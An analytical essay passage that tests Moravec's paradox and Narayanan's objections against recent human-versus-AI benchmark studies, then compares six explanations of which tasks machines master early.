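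Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy for computers, he had in mind programs of the 1970s such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks by following explicit rules. Such programs succeeded only in closed domains, where someone can specify all the rules. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines, so by their own account such reasoning is not easy. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that it can't work without abilities that evolved much earlier.

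Narayanan blames Moravec's paradox for two mistakes. People who think reasoning is easy for machines expect superhuman scientists and chief executives soon. People who think robotics is hard feel safe from it, though a breakthrough could come at any time. Researchers once used computer vision as an example of a hard problem, until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Narayanan advises people to stop predicting and prepare for technology that already exists, since it spreads slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power. The advice suits driverless taxis better than chatbots, which spread much faster.

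### Replies to the objection

Narayanan is right that the selection of tasks can create a correlation, but his alternative also depends on which tasks are selected. There is no complete list of tasks to sample from. The correlation in the example is zero because it includes two tasks of each kind, and a different mixture could give almost any correlation.

Two of his four groups also matter little to an ordering of human abilities. Nobody can reliably forecast share prices, so that is not a human ability left for machines to match, and machines long ago mastered the tasks that are easy for both. A defender of Moravec can restrict the claim to tasks that people can do and machines can't. The prediction is then that machines will master those requiring perception and dexterity last, which could turn out to be false whatever the correlation across all possible tasks.

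This description of Moravec is also not quite fair. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec called computers "shallow bowls" and expected reasoning programs to keep lacking common sense. Like Narayanan, he thought common-sense reasoning rests on older abilities, so he expected robots to acquire it before reasoning programs did.

The claim that nobody had tested the paradox was slightly too strong even in January 2026. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) had already broken it into measurable parts, including how much people vary at a task and how much data exists. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of a text task and a language, and models tended to do well on the same ones as people, with a rank correlation of 0.52. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) found a positive correlation across six tests designed for children, though the models were very good at vocabulary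 and very bad at mentally rotating shapes.

The most direct test is *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026). It used 100 puzzles from several families, such as mazes, arithmetic and Minesweeper, and measured how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within a family, the puzzles that took people longer also led the models to generate more text. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, about as high as those between models. But across all the puzzles the correlation was negative, largely because of mazes and arithmetic. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model.

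Moravec's paradox therefore holds across different kinds of task but not within each kind. Narayanan's warning still applies to the pattern across kinds, since a set of puzzles without arithmetic or mazes might have shown no negative correlation.

### Closed domains after 2026

As an alternative to the paradox, Narayanan suggests that reasoning may be limited by a lack of ways to check it. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately, but a system that wrote millions of legal arguments would have no such quick way to tell which were good. In medicine, the limit may be existing human knowledge. He named law and scientific research as open-ended domains in which AI reasoning able to replace human experts was "still very much unsolved".

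The mathematical results of 2026 support part of his account and count against another part. Mathematics has fully specified rules, and Lean can check a proof automatically, so his account would predict progress there. But mathematics is much broader than chess. A proof can draw on any branch of the subject, introduce new concepts and run to any length. Anyone who took "closed" to mean "small" would not have expected the proof about the zeros of the zeta function.

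Choosing which theorem is worth proving remains open-ended, and it is unclear how much of that choice OpenAI's model made. The experiment with unpublished machine learning papers fits Narayanan's distinction better. The agents did the engineering, which a computer can test, but failed to convince the original authors, who had to use judgement. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share in its AI research is evidence against the distinction, but it covers both open and closed work.

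If people call a domain closed whenever machines master it, no result could count against Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains. They can avoid this by classifying each domain beforehand, based on whether a computer can check the work. By that test, law, management and most laboratory science are still open, and the 2026 results don't show that machines can replace experts in those fields.

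### Six tasks

The next table compares the explanations with six tasks. Machines have mastered chess, single pictures and well-specified programming. They have not been shown to master full-length novels, laundry at human speed or running a company, though there is little evidence either way for novels and companies. "Early" means before the tasks that machines still can't do. Some entries are interpretations, since Dreyfus, for example, did not discuss laundry. The row for thinking time uses the stronger rule, which Ng did not endorse.

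| Explanation | Chess | Pictures | Programming | Novels | Laundry | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age (Moravec) | Early: hit | Late: miss | Early: hit | Late: hit | Late: hit | Late: hit |
| Evolutionary pressure and data (Erdil) | Early: hit | Early: hit | Early: hit | Early: miss | Late: hit | Mixed |
| Formal rules (Dreyfus) | Early: hit | Late: miss | Late: miss | Late: hit | Late: hit | Late: hit |
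| Thinking time (after Ng) | Late: miss | Late: miss | Late: miss | Late: hit | Early: miss | Late: hit |
| Supply of examples | Early: hit | Early: hit | Early: hit | Early: miss | Late: hit | Late: hit |
| Ease of checking (Wei, Karpathy) | Early: hit | Late: miss | Early: hit | Late: hit | Late: hit | Late: hit |

The supply of examples and the ease of checking each explain five out of six cases, and they agree on most tasks. Code, for example, is both plentiful and testable, while a company's decisions are neither well recorded nor quick to judge. Art has an enormous stock of examples but no agreed test of quality, and machines still learned to make pictures that people like, which favours the supply of examples as the explanation. Research mathematics has fewer examples but an excellent test, and there the ease of checking predicted better.

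The two explanations can be combined into the claim that machines master a task early if it has plenty of examples or its results are easy to check. This claim fits everything in the table except novels. A defender could explain that exception by pointing out that a library contains billions of sentences but far fewer complete plots, and that a reader needs days to rate a novel but only a second to rate a picture. Both points are reasonable, but they are made with the result already known, and with enough such adjustments, any of the explanations could fit the record.

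A score of five is not impressive in any case, because someone who tossed a coin for each task would get at least five right about 11% of the time. If six people did so, there would be an even chance that at least one scored that well. The data and verifiability explanations also had the advantage of hindsight for pictures and chess. According to an AI-generated summary on MarketNews of one of his talks, Karpathy has since added another factor, the amount of attention laboratories give a task in training. This factor probably does matter, and it would explain IBM's success at chess, but it can account for almost any outcome unless somebody measures the attention first.

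Forecasts that could still be proved wrong are more useful. Wei expects that within a few years machines will solve every solvable problem that has all five of his properties. Erdil expects machines to write novels before they replace plumbers. If a robot can repair the pipes in an unfamiliar house before a machine can write a novel that people want to finish, his version of the evolutionary explanation will be wrong, and the data explanation will be less plausible.
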